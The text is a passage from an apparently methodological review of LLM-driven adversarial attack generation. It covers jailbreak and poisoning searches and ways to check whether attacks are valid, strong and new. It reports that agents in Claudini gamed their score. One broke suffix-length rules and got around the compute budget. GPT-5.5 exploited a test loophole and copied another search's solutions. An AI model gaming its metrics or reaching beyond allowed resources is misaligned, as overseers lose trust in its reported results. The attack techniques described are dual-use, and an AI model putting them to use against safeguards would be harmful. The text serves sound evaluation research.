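Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Blind Spot Navigation*, search for ordinary-looking content that vision-language models describe badly, rather than perturbing a picture. GPT-4o writes descriptions of scenes, an image generator draws them, and the target model describes what it sees. The score measures how well the objects, attributes and relations in the target's answer match the original description. GPT-4o then combines and varies the descriptions that led to the lowest scores. One run takes six rounds, 1,650 queries and about 15 hours.

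The average captioning score across seven models, which are now old, fell by 73% from its level on random descriptions. LLaVA's score fell from 0.49 to 0.11 and GPT-4o's from 0.51 to 0.22. The searches converged on particular themes, such as monks and scripture for GPT-4o and jellyfish and mermaids for Qwen2-VL.

A low score could also mean that the image generator drew the scene wrongly. The team asked people to rate 50 pictures from different stages of the search, and the match between text and picture stayed at 4.0 out of 5 throughout, so drawing errors probably don't explain the fall. Some of the fall may still come from the scoring method, because a correct but short answer loses points when the original description is detailed. A tester should read the answers before treating monks as a blind spot.

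Pan and colleagues based their prompts partly on earlier work, including L-AutoDA, which Guo, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024. L-AutoDA was an early use of a language model to design complete algorithms for attacking image classifiers when the attacker sees only the classifier's final decision.

Kang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to classifiers that keep learning new classes from a handful of examples each. Their program, ACraft, adds poisoned samples to the training data. A language model writes an explanation of each attack and the code for it, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning selects the next step: a new attack, a refinement or a combination. The score rises with the accuracy lost on old and new classes, and falls with the computation used and the size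 of the changes.

On a standard set of small photographs, ACraft cut the average accuracy of a classifier called CLOSER from 62.78% to 17.13%, based on the results for each learning session. (The paper's text gives 23.10%.) Four well-known attacks reduced it only to between 58.00% and 60.10%. The comparison favours ACraft, because those four were designed to fool finished classifiers rather than to poison their training. The paper also reports a drop of 58.89 points for ACraft, but measures it from the accuracy before any new classes arrive. Measured from the same starting point as the other attacks, the drop is 45.65 points, still about ten times the largest drop among the other four.

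When asked once for an attack, without any feedback, GPT-4o-mini lowered the classifier's score by an average of 19.10 points over four runs. With the feedback loop, the average drop was 53.69 points for GPT-4o-mini and between 46.75 and 52.98 for five other language models. Having a loop seems to matter more than which of these models runs it.

The last design attacks language models that make plans, and it changes only names. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026), a planning task defines its actions, objects and rules with words such as "pick up" and "key". Replacing each word consistently with another does not change the solution, so a conventional planning program can still solve the task. Obadinma and Zhu used such a program to check that every renamed task was still solvable, which makes their attack unusually easy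 to validate.

They trained a small language model to choose misleading names. It earned a reward when the target's plan failed, and a smaller reward for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. A second model sometimes read the target's reasoning and suggested which kinds of name were causing errors. The table shows how often DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini produced a working plan when they had to answer in a single response.

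| Task and planner | Original names (%) | Random words (%) | Names from the untrained model (%) | Names from the trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 73 | 63 | 14 |
| Unlock a door, o4-mini | 93 | 57 | 70 | 16 |
| Stack blocks, DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 56 | 55 | 33 |
| Stack blocks, o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 72 | 40 |

The training clearly helped on the door task, but for o4-mini on the blocks task, random words did almost as much damage. Obadinma and Zhu report drops of over 70%, though the effect varied widely. When DeepSeek-R1 could act step by step and see the results, its success at walking to a named object fell only from 100% to 92%.

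When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 what the misleading names meant, it could usually work them out. It planned well again once its own translations replaced those names. An obvious defence is to have the planner translate the task first, and a tester should try this before concluding that the planner is fragile.

### How new the attacks are

People designed all of these systems, so it is fair to judge the language model by what it adds once the system is running. The table does this using the four levels introduced earlier: a new input, a new strategy, a new algorithm and a new kind of change.

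| System | What the language model produces | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| The four-step agent in AutoAdvExBench | Code that recovers a gradient and runs a standard attack | Mostly 1; 3 when it has to devise a substitute gradient |
| DarkLLM | A vector that steers a noise generator | 1 |
| Blind Spot Navigation | Descriptions of scenes | 1 within its own rules; 4 for a defence against small pixel changes |
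| L-AutoDA | Attack algorithms | 3 |
| ACraft | Attack code for poisoning training data | 3, unless the code only recombines known methods |
| The planner attack | Misleading names | 1 |

Blind Spot Navigation reaches level 4 only when the tester compares it with a threat model that its designers never adopted. Even then, the language model didn't come up with the new kind of change. Pan and colleagues decided that the search would vary the content of pictures, and two earlier methods had already done this with image classifiers. People also chose poisoning and renaming before the search began. A tester who wants to cover new kinds of change still has to think of them, or give the generator a search space that doesn't fix the kind of change in advance.

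## Checking that a generated attack is valid and strong

A program that searches for attacks may find ways to raise its score without finding a valid attack. It may use inputs that no attacker could send, change a question's meaning so that the model's new answer is correct, or get harmless answers that a judge mistakes for harmful ones. A tester can rule these out in order by checking that the attack stays within the threat model, that the input kept its meaning, and that answers judged harmful are actually harmful. To show that the attack is stronger than older ones, the tester must give the older attacks the same budget and tuning, and repeat the comparison on goals and models that the search did not use.

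### Inputs that nobody could send

The *Claudini* programs, GCG and other attacks that choose tokens directly may find suffixes that become different tokens when typed as text. For example, if an attack places the tokens "un" and "able" side by side, the software that splits typed text into tokens may read them as the single token "unable", so the model gets a different input from the one that worked.

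Older tools check for this problem by converting only the attack string from tokens to text and back. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing jailbreaks, converts the whole conversation, because tokens can also merge where the attack string meets the surrounding text. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, this check caught 2% more impossible token sequences than existing tools did, and the difference affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check were impossible to type.

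Testers can avoid most of this by saving the finished attack in the form an attacker would send, as plain text or an ordinary image file, and running it again through the public interface. They should also apply any clean-up that the real system does, because some attacks on text classifiers rely on invisible or look-alike characters that ordinary software can remove. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-written text, therefore reports a separate result after such a clean-up, and at least one detector regained some of its accuracy.

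### Text attacks that change the meaning

In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe an attack that replaced "love" with "hate" in a positive film review, so the classifier was right to change its answer. They call an altered text valid if the correct label stays the same and the part that determines the label keeps its meaning. Three annotators voted on samples of successful attacks and found only 25.5% valid for an attack that swaps in words suited to the context, 20.0% for one that uses synonyms and 31.5% for one that adds typos.

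Validity depends heavily on how much of the text an attack changes. The table gives the percentage of valid texts among 50 successful attacks of each kind. The first column gives the share of characters changed for typos and the share of words changed for the other attacks.

| Share of the text changed | Synonyms | Words suited to the context | Typos | Changed word endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
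| 5% | 44 | 46 | 96 | 100 |
| 10% | 32 | 44 | 94 | 100 |
| 30% | 20 | 32 | 26 | 100 |
| 50% | 14 | 20 | 6 | 98 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 | 2 | 98 |

The overall percentages are almost exactly the averages of the rows from 10% to 80%, so they include texts in which the attack changed most of the words. But synonyms do badly even when the attack changes one word in twenty, probably because the search keeps only swaps that change the classifier's answer, and changing the text's meaning is an easy way to do that.

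Real weaknesses remain after a tester throws out the invalid attacks. When Chen and colleagues changed 5% of the characters and tried at least 100 versions of each text, a classifier's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 35.5%, and nearly all of the successful attacks at that level were valid.

Two later human checks, both on contest entries, found even fewer valid attacks. People who read the attacks in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) judged that 11% kept the original meaning. One attack changed a professional athlete into a professional maid. Automatic similarity scores were much higher, partly because the measure averages over sentences, so one false sentence in a text of six hardly lowers the score. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), 7% of the sampled attacks kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.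 Nearly all of those samples targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks, which may have pushed the search towards drastic changes.

Newer attacks of this type still often produce awkward text. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to grade the output of five word-swapping attacks, and it rated only 28% to 38% of the altered film reviews as fluent.

Rewrites by language models read much better. In *Beyond Global Scalars*, three annotators checked 300 rewrites by six recent models and found at least 92% fluent and on topic. This doesn't show that 92% were valid in the sense used by Chen and colleagues, because a rewrite can stay on topic while reversing a review's verdict. The sample also doesn't seem to have been limited to rewrites that fooled a detector.

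A tester should have people read a sample of the successful attacks rather than rely on automatic filters alone. Chen and colleagues compared human judgements with filters based on grammar errors, sentence similarity and how predictable the text is, and none of the filters reliably separated valid from invalid attacks. The share of the text that had changed was a better guide.

Invalid attacks also make the score easy to misread. Suppose an attack changes the classifier's answer on 80 of 100 texts, and readers find 20 of the altered texts valid. The test then shows only that accuracy under attack is at most 80%, not that it is at most 20%. The other 60 altered texts may still have valid attacks that the search missed because it stopped at an invalid version. The tester has to rerun the search on those texts and make it reject invalid versions as it goes.

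### Measuring the judge

Checking an attack on a chatbot usually means judging whether the answer is really harmful, and a language model often does this. Rando and colleagues list three problems with such judges. They fall short of human judgement, and many simply count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. An attack on the chatbot can also fool the judge. Finally, if a defence uses the same judge as a filter, it will get a perfect score, because the filter blocks every answer the judge would have counted as harmful.

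Before relying on a judge, a tester can compare its verdicts with people's. For *SARSteer* (2025), a defence for language models that take audio input, annotators labelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge flagged 226 answers, and people agreed on 183 of them, so its precision is 81%. It found 183 of the 186 answers that people called unsafe, so its recall is 98%. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

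$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\approx 0.89$$

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what luck would produce. The judge and the people agreed on 90.8% of the answers. If each had handed out the same number of "safe" and "unsafe" labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 51.2%. Kappa is the share of the remaining gap that the judge closes:

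$$\kappa=\frac{0.908-0.512}{1-0.512}\approx 0.81$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than luck.

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter a lot. Gautam and colleagues compared the combined vote of AutoRISE's three judges with human labels on 1,100 responses from three datasets. They began with the instructions from StrongREJECT, an existing benchmark, but these led the judges to flag answers that merely discussed a harmful topic. They switched to instructions that ask whether the answer gives usable directions for wrongdoing or otherwise helps someone do harm.

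| Source of the responses | F1, old instructions (%) | F1, new instructions (%) | Kappa, old | Kappa, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench (100) | 62.8 | 88.1 | 0.258 | 0.805 |
| WildGuardMix (500) | 75.9 | 87.6 | 0.412 | 0.772 |
| JailJudge (500) | 84.9 | 88.8 | 0.712 | 0.792 |
| Mean | 74.5 | 88.2 | 0.461 | 0.790 |

Mean precision rose from 66.5% to 91.3%, while mean recall fell from 90.6% to 86.0%. This is a good trade for a search program, which would otherwise learn to produce false successes. The means slightly overstate the improvement, because JailbreakBench counts as much as each of the other two datasets with a fifth of the responses. Weighted by dataset size, average F1 rises by about nine points instead of 14. Gautam and colleagues compared both sets of instructions on the same responses. If errors on those responses guided the rewrite, the comparison may also slightly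 overstate how much better the new instructions are.

### Judges under attack

All the responses in that test came from existing datasets, whereas AutoRISE's judges have to grade answers to attacks the agent has just invented. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that judges can do much worse when grading chatbots' answers to attacks. It compares the verdicts of four specialised judge models with 6,642 human labels on answers from four chatbots under five kinds of attack. The annotators saw the original harmful request, without the attack's changes, next to the chatbot's answer.

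On a set in which half the answers were harmful, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One judge's accuracy was 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% on a larger Gemma model's answers. Changing the threshold for "harmful" didn't help much.

This was a harder test than a random sample of answers would have been. To save labelling, the team first ran another judge over all the outputs and labelled only the answers that it flagged as harmful. Most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, had therefore already dropped out. So the result doesn't mean that judges are wrong half the time in ordinary use. But flagged answers are exactly what an attack success rate counts, and by the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, or 22%. (The text prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but it also describes low harm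 ratings as the most common.)

A judge's false positives inflate the success rate much more when an attack gets many tries. Suppose an attack never works, but the judge wrongly marks 5% of failed answers as successes, and the tester counts a goal as achieved if the judge passes any of 50 answers. If the errors are independent, the reported success rate will be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This effect inflates the measured success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

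Annotators didn't clearly rate the answers as more harmful after longer optimisation either. Any generator that learns from a judge may therefore be learning what the judge gets wrong.

Voting may not solve the problem, because judges make some of the same mistakes. On answers that all the other judges had misjudged, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. AutoRISE's judges are larger general-purpose models from three companies, so their mistakes may overlap less, but only human labels on AutoRISE's own successes could confirm that. A tester should have people read several flagged answers for each goal and use a different judge for the final test from the one that guided the search.

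### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

If the tester knows how often the judge is wrong, they can correct the reported rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Let θ be the true success rate, *q*₁ the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *q*₀ the share of failures that it correctly rejects. The judge then reports a rate of

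$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

on average. Solving for θ gives the correction. Suppose the judge reports 8%, catches 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 5% of failures, so that *q*₀ is 0.95:

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}=\frac{0.08+0.95-1}{0.95+0.90-1}=\frac{0.03}{0.85}\approx 0.035$$

The true success rate is about 3.5%, less than half the reported 8%. In 1,000 attempts, about 35 would really succeed, and the judge would count 32 of them. It would also wrongly count 48 of the 965 failures as successes, for a total of 80.

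The same judge underestimates the success rate of a strong attack. If the true rate were 80%, the judge would report 73%. With these error rates, it overestimates true rates below one third and underestimates those above.

The corrected figure is also less certain than it looks, because the tester has to estimate the judge's error rates from human labels. Suppose the 8% comes from 1,000 attempts, and the error rates come from 100 real successes and 100 failures labelled by people. Using Lee and colleagues' formula, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0% to about 8%, so the attack may not work at all. With 1,000 labelled failures and the same 100 successes, the interval narrows to roughly 1% to 6%. When success is rare, labelling more failures helps most, because nearly all the attempts the judge could get wrong are failures. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small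 pilot sample first and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between successes and failures.

The correction is unreliable when the judge is close to guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If a judge catches 55% of successes and wrongly counts 50% of failures as successes, the denominator is the difference between those rates, 0.05, and an error of one point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points. The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled answers as on the ones it grades. Since judges' accuracy varies with the attack and the chatbot, the labelled answers should come from the attack and the chatbot under test.

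### The same budget and the same tuning

More tries also produce more real successes. An attack that works on 5% of tries will achieve about 40% of goals in ten tries and 92% in fifty, if the tries are independent. Comparing an attack that had fifty tries with a baseline (an older attack used for comparison) that had ten therefore mostly measures the effect of the extra tries.

Counting tries isn't always enough, because attacks use computation differently. GCG does a lot of computation to find one prompt, whereas Best-of-N does almost none and collects many answers instead. *AdversariaLLM* records the number of times the target model runs, the time taken and the number of arithmetic operations, and it separates the resources used to find a prompt from those used to sample answers. The most useful measure depends on the threat model. The number of queries matters most against a service that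 blocks suspicious users, and the amount of computation matters more when the attacker has a copy of the model.

The baselines also have to work properly. *AdversariaLLM* fixed errors in how existing tools handled tokens, which raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models with the same attack, goals and model weights. A new attack compared with the faulty version of GCG could have looked stronger only because of those errors.

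Tuning a baseline attack can make just as much difference. In the *Claudini* tests, tuning I-GCG lowered its mean loss across five models from 3.43 to 2.51. But the tuning used only one of those models, Qwen-2.5-7B. For ADC, another older attack, tuning lowered the loss on that model from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on each of the other four. A fair comparison therefore includes both the tuned and default versions of each baseline, as *Claudini* did for its strongest ones.

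### Choosing the best of many attacks

A search that tries many programs and reports the best one will usually overstate how good it is. Suppose an agent writes 100 variants of an attack, each of which truly succeeds half the time, and tests each on 50 goals. Luck alone spreads the measured rates around 50% with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}}\approx 0.071$$

The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring variant is therefore expected to score about 68% (50 + 2.5 × 7.1), even though it is no better than the other 99. A baseline with a true rate of 55%, tested once, would seem 13 points worse than this variant when it is five points better.

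Testing on 500 goals would reduce the best variant's expected score to about 56%. With only ten variants and 50 goals, it would be about 61%. Variants of the same program tend to succeed on the same goals, which usually makes the effect smaller in practice but doesn't eliminate it.

The tester can remove this selection bias by choosing the winner on one set of goals and measuring it on another. On 50 new goals, the winner's expected score is 50% again. The tester can use the new goals only once, because changing the attack in response to the result and retesting it on the same goals makes them part of the search.

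Testing an attack on held-out goals is enough to support a claim about one particular system. Claiming that the attack works in general also requires testing it on held-out models, which is often the harder test, as it was for RedDarwin's evolved programs.

### Two agents that gamed their score

In both of the main incidents in *Claudini*, a search lowered its loss without producing a better attack. In the first, Claude was developing attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, and its training loss was measured on a single harmful request. After about 95 versions, it had run out of real improvements. It then made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched through random seeds for a lucky start, and began each run from the previous run's best suffix, which got around the computing budget. Its best program without these tricks had a training loss of about 1.19. Searching through seeds lowered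 the loss to 0.60, and reusing suffixes lowered it to 0.03.

The programs did not do well on held-out requests, which exposed the trick. A lucky seed or a recycled suffix is of little use on requests other than the one it came from. A fixed limit on suffix length and a budget that counted all earlier runs would have stopped two of the tricks sooner. The evaluation program should enforce such limits itself, since an agent that can edit the attack may also get around a rule that is only in its instructions.

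In the second incident, GPT-5.5 used the loophole in the random-target test, where the suffix has room for the whole target. Within eight attempts, the agent put the target itself into the starting suffix. The rules allowed this, but it avoided the problem the test was supposed to measure. The resulting program had a loss of 0.09 on training targets and 0.04 on held-out ones, lower than any other agent's best program.

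Testing on held-out targets couldn't reveal this shortcut, because it works for every target. The team told the agent to stop using it. They also tested the program that used it on a different task, prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign, where it did worse than the best tuned older attack. GPT-5.5's best program without the shortcut had beaten that attack.

In a separate run, GPT-5.5's agent found that Claude's search was using the same graphics cards. It looked up Claude's current solutions and tried to build on them. The team stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. The usual checks would not have revealed the copying, because a copied program can still be a good attack. Testers who want to count two searches as independent evidence need to run them on separate machines, or at least read the logs.

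## Checking that a generated attack is new

A generated attack can be valid and strong but still be a reworded version of a known attack. Such an attack may lower a defence's robustness score, but it is weak evidence about how the defence handles attacks nobody has listed. Whether an attack is new depends on what the tester compares it with, and researchers use four kinds of comparison.

| Measure | An attack counts as new if | What the measure misses |
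|---|---|---|
| Distance between texts | its wording is unlike that of earlier attacks | Old ideas in new words, and new ideas in old words |
| Held-back category | it belongs to a category missing from the generator's examples | Categories that nobody has named |
| Reconstruction | known components can't account for it | New ways of combining the components |
| Ancestry | its ideas have no source in earlier programs | Ideas that the model remembers from its training data |

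### Distance between texts

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such lists. It is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have little in common.

AutoRISE, in which a coding agent rewrites a whole attack program, uses this measure for the novelty term in its score. If *P*ᵢ is the set of prompts in round *i*, the term is

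$$n_i=\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{q\,\in\,P_{i-1}\cup P_{i-2}\cup P_{i-3}}\cos(p,q)<0.85\Big]$$

A prompt counts as new if its similarity to every prompt from the last three rounds is below 0.85. If 40 of a round's 50 prompts pass, the novelty term is 0.8. This term has a weight of 10%, so it adds 0.08 to the score. Raising it from 0 to 1 adds as much to the score as raising the success rate by 17 percentage points.

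An agent can earn this reward without finding a new mechanism. It can take a request disguised as a peer review and disguise it as legal testimony instead, or use the same disguise for a different harmful topic. It can also exploit the program's short memory by rotating four batches of prompts that differ enough from one another. Each batch would return just after the program had forgotten it, so the agent could score a perfect 1 in every round. Prompts that fail also count.

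The opposite error can also occur. AutoRISE has a rule that sends each type of attack to the model that was vulnerable to it. This rule doesn't change the wording of the attacks, so it has no effect on the novelty term, however much it helps.

Gautam and colleagues use the term only to keep the search moving, which is reasonable. *Metis* (2026) goes further and presents low embedding similarity between its attacker's strategies and the predefined ones as confirmation that the strategies are new. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) also measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Under the original model, the trained attacker's prompts had much higher perplexity than the original model's own, and the paper calls this strong evidence of novelty. But training an attacker changes how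 it writes, so its prompts would probably have higher perplexity even if it had only picked up odd phrasing.

*The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), a study of how language models generate ideas, warns that embedding distances can reflect style as well as content. It does not compare texts from different model families, because the choice of model usually affects the distance more than the idea does. Testers can reduce these problems by comparing only attacks that have the same goal and come from the same model. Even then, a large distance does not establish that an attack is new, but it is a reason to read the two attacks side by side.

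### Holding back a category

A stricter test hides a known category from the generator and checks whether it finds attacks of that kind anyway. Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, appear to have been the first to define the task formally. The generator starts from toxic comments and has to write new ones that are still toxic, that the classifier labels as harmless, and that belong to a type of toxicity the starting comments lack.

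They used CivilComments, a set of forum comments that people had labelled with five types of toxicity. For each test, they held back one type and drew 25 seed comments that didn't belong to it. The attacks targeted the toxicity classifier of Perspective API, a free service for screening comments. PaLM 2, a Google language model, wrote most of the attacks with its safety filters off and also judged whether each output belonged to the held-back type.

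The main comparison covers three methods. WordNet swaps words for synonyms. Polyjuice uses GPT-2, a much older language model, to rewrite a comment, for example by negating it or moving phrases around. Discover-Adapt, the team's own method, first has PaLM 2 name a kind of toxicity outside the five labels, such as misandry. It then has the model rewrite the seed comment to express that kind of toxicity in a way that is harder to detect.

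The table shows the percentage of outputs that fooled the classifier, that belonged to the held-back type, and that did both.

| Held-back type | Polyjuice: fooled | Polyjuice: type | Polyjuice: both | Discover-Adapt: fooled | Discover-Adapt: type | Discover-Adapt: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 43.6 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 21.6 | 26.0 | 5.0 |
| Sexually explicit | 46.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 31.5 | 14.1 | 3.5 |
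| Insult | 35.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 18.5 | 3.6 |
| Obscene | 47.8 | 13.8 | 0.8 | 32.4 | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Threat | 48.6 | 13.2 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 14.0 | 2.6 |

(Discover-Adapt has the same figure for fooling the classifier, with the same margin of error, in the first and last rows. One of them may be a copying mistake.)

For every method, fewer than 6% of outputs met both conditions. WordNet's rate was 2% for obscene comments and 0% for the other types. Each figure is an average over ten samples of 50 outputs, so 5% means two or three comments per sample.

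Discover-Adapt scored low mostly because it rarely met either condition. With identity attacks held back, 21.6% of its outputs fooled the classifier and 26.0% were of the right type. If the two were unrelated, 5.6% would do both, and 5.0% did. Obscene comments are the exception. There, 5.7% would be expected to do both but only 1.2% did, perhaps because obscene words are easy for a classifier to spot.

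A method can fool the classifier often without finding new kinds of attack. In a further test with identity attacks held back, PaLM 2 explained why a comment was toxic and then used the explanation to disguise it. This fooled the classifier 57.2% of the time, the highest rate of any method, but none of the successful outputs was an identity attack. Discover-Adapt produced identity attacks 26.0% of the time when it sampled five kinds of toxicity from a list of 25 that PaLM 2 had suggested from its general knowledge of forums, compared with 13.4% when the model looked for ideas in the seed comment.

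The judge, PaLM 2, recognised the five types with only 76% to 86% accuracy on balanced test samples. It also labelled 34% of WordNet's outputs obscene when that type was held back, though swapping synonyms can hardly make a third of ordinary comments obscene. Either the judge mislabelled many of them or the seeds were already obscene. The true discovery rates may therefore be even lower than those in the table.

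The 5% does not establish a limit on current generators, because PaLM 2 dates from 2023 and Discover-Adapt had no feedback loop for learning from failed attempts. Testers can easily repeat the experiment with their own generator by removing one attack family from its seed library and counting how often the generator finds that family again.

Even a high score in such a test would be evidence of rediscovery rather than invention. PaLM 2's training data certainly contained threats and insults, so leaving them out of the seeds didn't make them new to the model. The five types also describe what a comment says, not how it gets past the classifier, so an old method of evasion applied to a new type of toxicity would pass the test. An unknown type would not count as a success, because the test counts only comments in the one category that the tester held back.

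The result also depends on how distinct the held-out category is. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) held back whole jailbreak types when training a detector. Three of them belonged to one larger group, so holding back any one of the three left similar attacks in the training data. The detector did worst on the most distinct type, appeals to ethics, missing 8% of those attacks.

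*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) uses a language model to check whether a candidate attack is equivalent to any entry on a list of known manipulation patterns. This method can recognise a category that nobody had named, but the verdict depends on how broadly the entries are worded. An entry as broad as "role play" could cover many different attacks.

### Rebuilding attacks from known parts

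In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker on 20 known ways of rewriting a harmful request, then let it practise against a defender that was also learning. They report that the attacker developed novel strategies. Their main example combines asking the model to play a role with translating the request into French. Both tricks are old, so the attack is new only if a new combination counts.

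Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, propose that most new jailbreaks are of this kind. One of their examples is the pretence of academic work, which turns up both in an attack based on persuasion and in AutoDAN-Turbo. They tested the idea in three steps:

1. They took 32 papers on jailbreaks from November 2022 to November 2024 and extracted 16,901 "skills", meaning the individual tactics that turn a plain harmful request into a jailbreak.
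2. They compressed the skills from attacks published before 15 August 2024 into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills, called primitives, each with a name and a definition.
3. They tried to reconstruct each skill from the later attacks as a mixture of a few primitives.

A reconstruction of this kind has the general form

$$s=\sum_{k=1}^{397} w_k\,d_k+e$$

where *s* represents the new skill, *d*ₖ the primitives and *w*ₖ their weights, nearly all of which are zero. The remainder *e* is whatever the primitives fail to explain. On average, a later skill needed only five to seven primitives. As Dabas and colleagues added more attacks, the dictionary explained unseen skills better at first, and then the improvement levelled off. They take this as a sign that new attacks contain less and less that is new.

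The result is good evidence that researchers reuse one another's tactics, and that a compact vocabulary can describe most of them. It doesn't prove that later attacks contained nothing new. Six primitives can be chosen from 397 in about five trillion ways, so somebody still had to find the combination that worked. The remainder could also contain a new mechanism, even if it is small on average. And reconstructing an attack after it appears is easier than predicting it.

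A good control would be to use the same dictionary to reconstruct things that aren't jailbreaks, such as ordinary sales tactics. If those also needed only five to seven primitives, the good fit would mainly reflect how general the primitives are. The time split is also limited, because the later attacks cover only about three months and all come from a research community whose members read the same papers. A levelling-off in that literature needn't mean that few attacks remain to be found. A more practical test of the hypothesis is to train a model on combinations of old skills and see whether this protects it against later attacks.

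Whether an attack counts as new also depends on how finely attacks are divided. Ma and colleagues divided the 65 programs that RedDarwin kept into mechanisms and found 364 distinct ones. Reuse was common, even among programs that the agent had invented without an assigned parent, but 364 mechanisms is a large set for 65 programs to share. With coarser mechanisms, more of the programs would look like repeats, and with finer ones, almost any program could be called a recombination.

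### Tracing a program's ancestry

When an agent writes attack programs, a tester can read the code and logs to see where each idea came from. *Claudini* does this for its search over white-box attacks. The run on random targets produced 124 versions, and at least 87 of them only changed the settings of an earlier one.

The agent reached its best program, version 82, in a few steps. It first merged tricks from several published methods, but soon abandoned the result, which had a loss of 5.24. It then combined two older techniques: ADC, which searches over continuous mixtures of tokens before settling on actual tokens, and LSGM, which scales down part of the gradient. After some tuning, this combination reached a loss of 0.54. In a separate branch, the agent changed how ADC adds up the losses from its parallel attempts, so that the number of attempts no longer affected the step size. This branch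 had a loss of 9.11 on its own, but merging it with the ADC and LSGM combination and tuning the settings brought the loss down to 0.12.

Panfilov and colleagues found new ideas mainly in how the attacks respond when an attempt stops improving. One version randomly replaces tokens, and another returns to the best state so far before doing so. Their best losses were 0.37 and 0.90, neither of which was close to the record in this run.

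A similar mechanism did better in the attack on OpenAI's safety classifier. One of the two searches combined a published attack with iterated local search, which slightly disturbs a good solution, improves it again and keeps the result if it is better. That program beat the other search's best program, which mixed two published attacks, by only two requests out of 40. Iterated local search was already a standard optimisation method by 2003, so only its use in this kind of attack was new.

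A family tree doesn't show which ideas came from the model's training data. Gautam and colleagues describe AutoRISE's two late discoveries, the cipher and the long series of harmless examples, as "structural inventions". Neither was among the starting techniques, but both closely match methods published in 2024, bijection learning and many-shot jailbreaking. The agent's instructions also included a list of attack techniques and hints about strategies for the strongest models. The agent may have worked out the ideas independently, but it is at least as likely that they came from its training data or a hint. A tester therefore has to search both the run's logs and the literature, including fields outside AI security, before calling an attack new.

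### Recombination or invention

The seed-library test in *Claudini* measured how much the agents depend on earlier work. Two agents searched for attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B, once with all 33 published methods and their results, and once with only GCG.

| Agent | Best training loss with all 33 methods | Best training loss with GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

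For Claude, the difference corresponds to a typical probability of about 89% per target token with the library and 12% without it. With only GCG, Claude also failed to match the 1.41 that ordinary tuning achieved with the older methods.

The agents given only GCG still had internet access, so the test doesn't show what an agent can do from scratch. Claude found a published method called Probe Sampling online and downloaded a small model to use with it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. The agents with the full library also started from the strongest older method, which may explain part of their advantage. The gap is still large for both agents, and a tester who wants the strongest attack should supply as many known methods as possible.

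Panfilov and colleagues report no fundamental algorithmic novelty in their agent's attacks, but they suspect that their set-up was part of the reason. The agent had to write and run a complete attack before learning anything, whereas a human researcher can test part of an idea, look at why it fails and build an intuition for the problem. Panfilov and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on what research agents can do.

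Evidence from outside security gives this reply some support. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models edit small programs in chains of 300 successive edits, accepting every valid edit, good or bad. They then reduced each program to a skeleton that keeps its loops and branches but replaces the specific actions with placeholders. In 87% of the 150 chains, more than 93% of the edits led back to an earlier skeleton. A typical chain produced about ten different skeletons, compared with about 143 for a conventional method that makes random changes.

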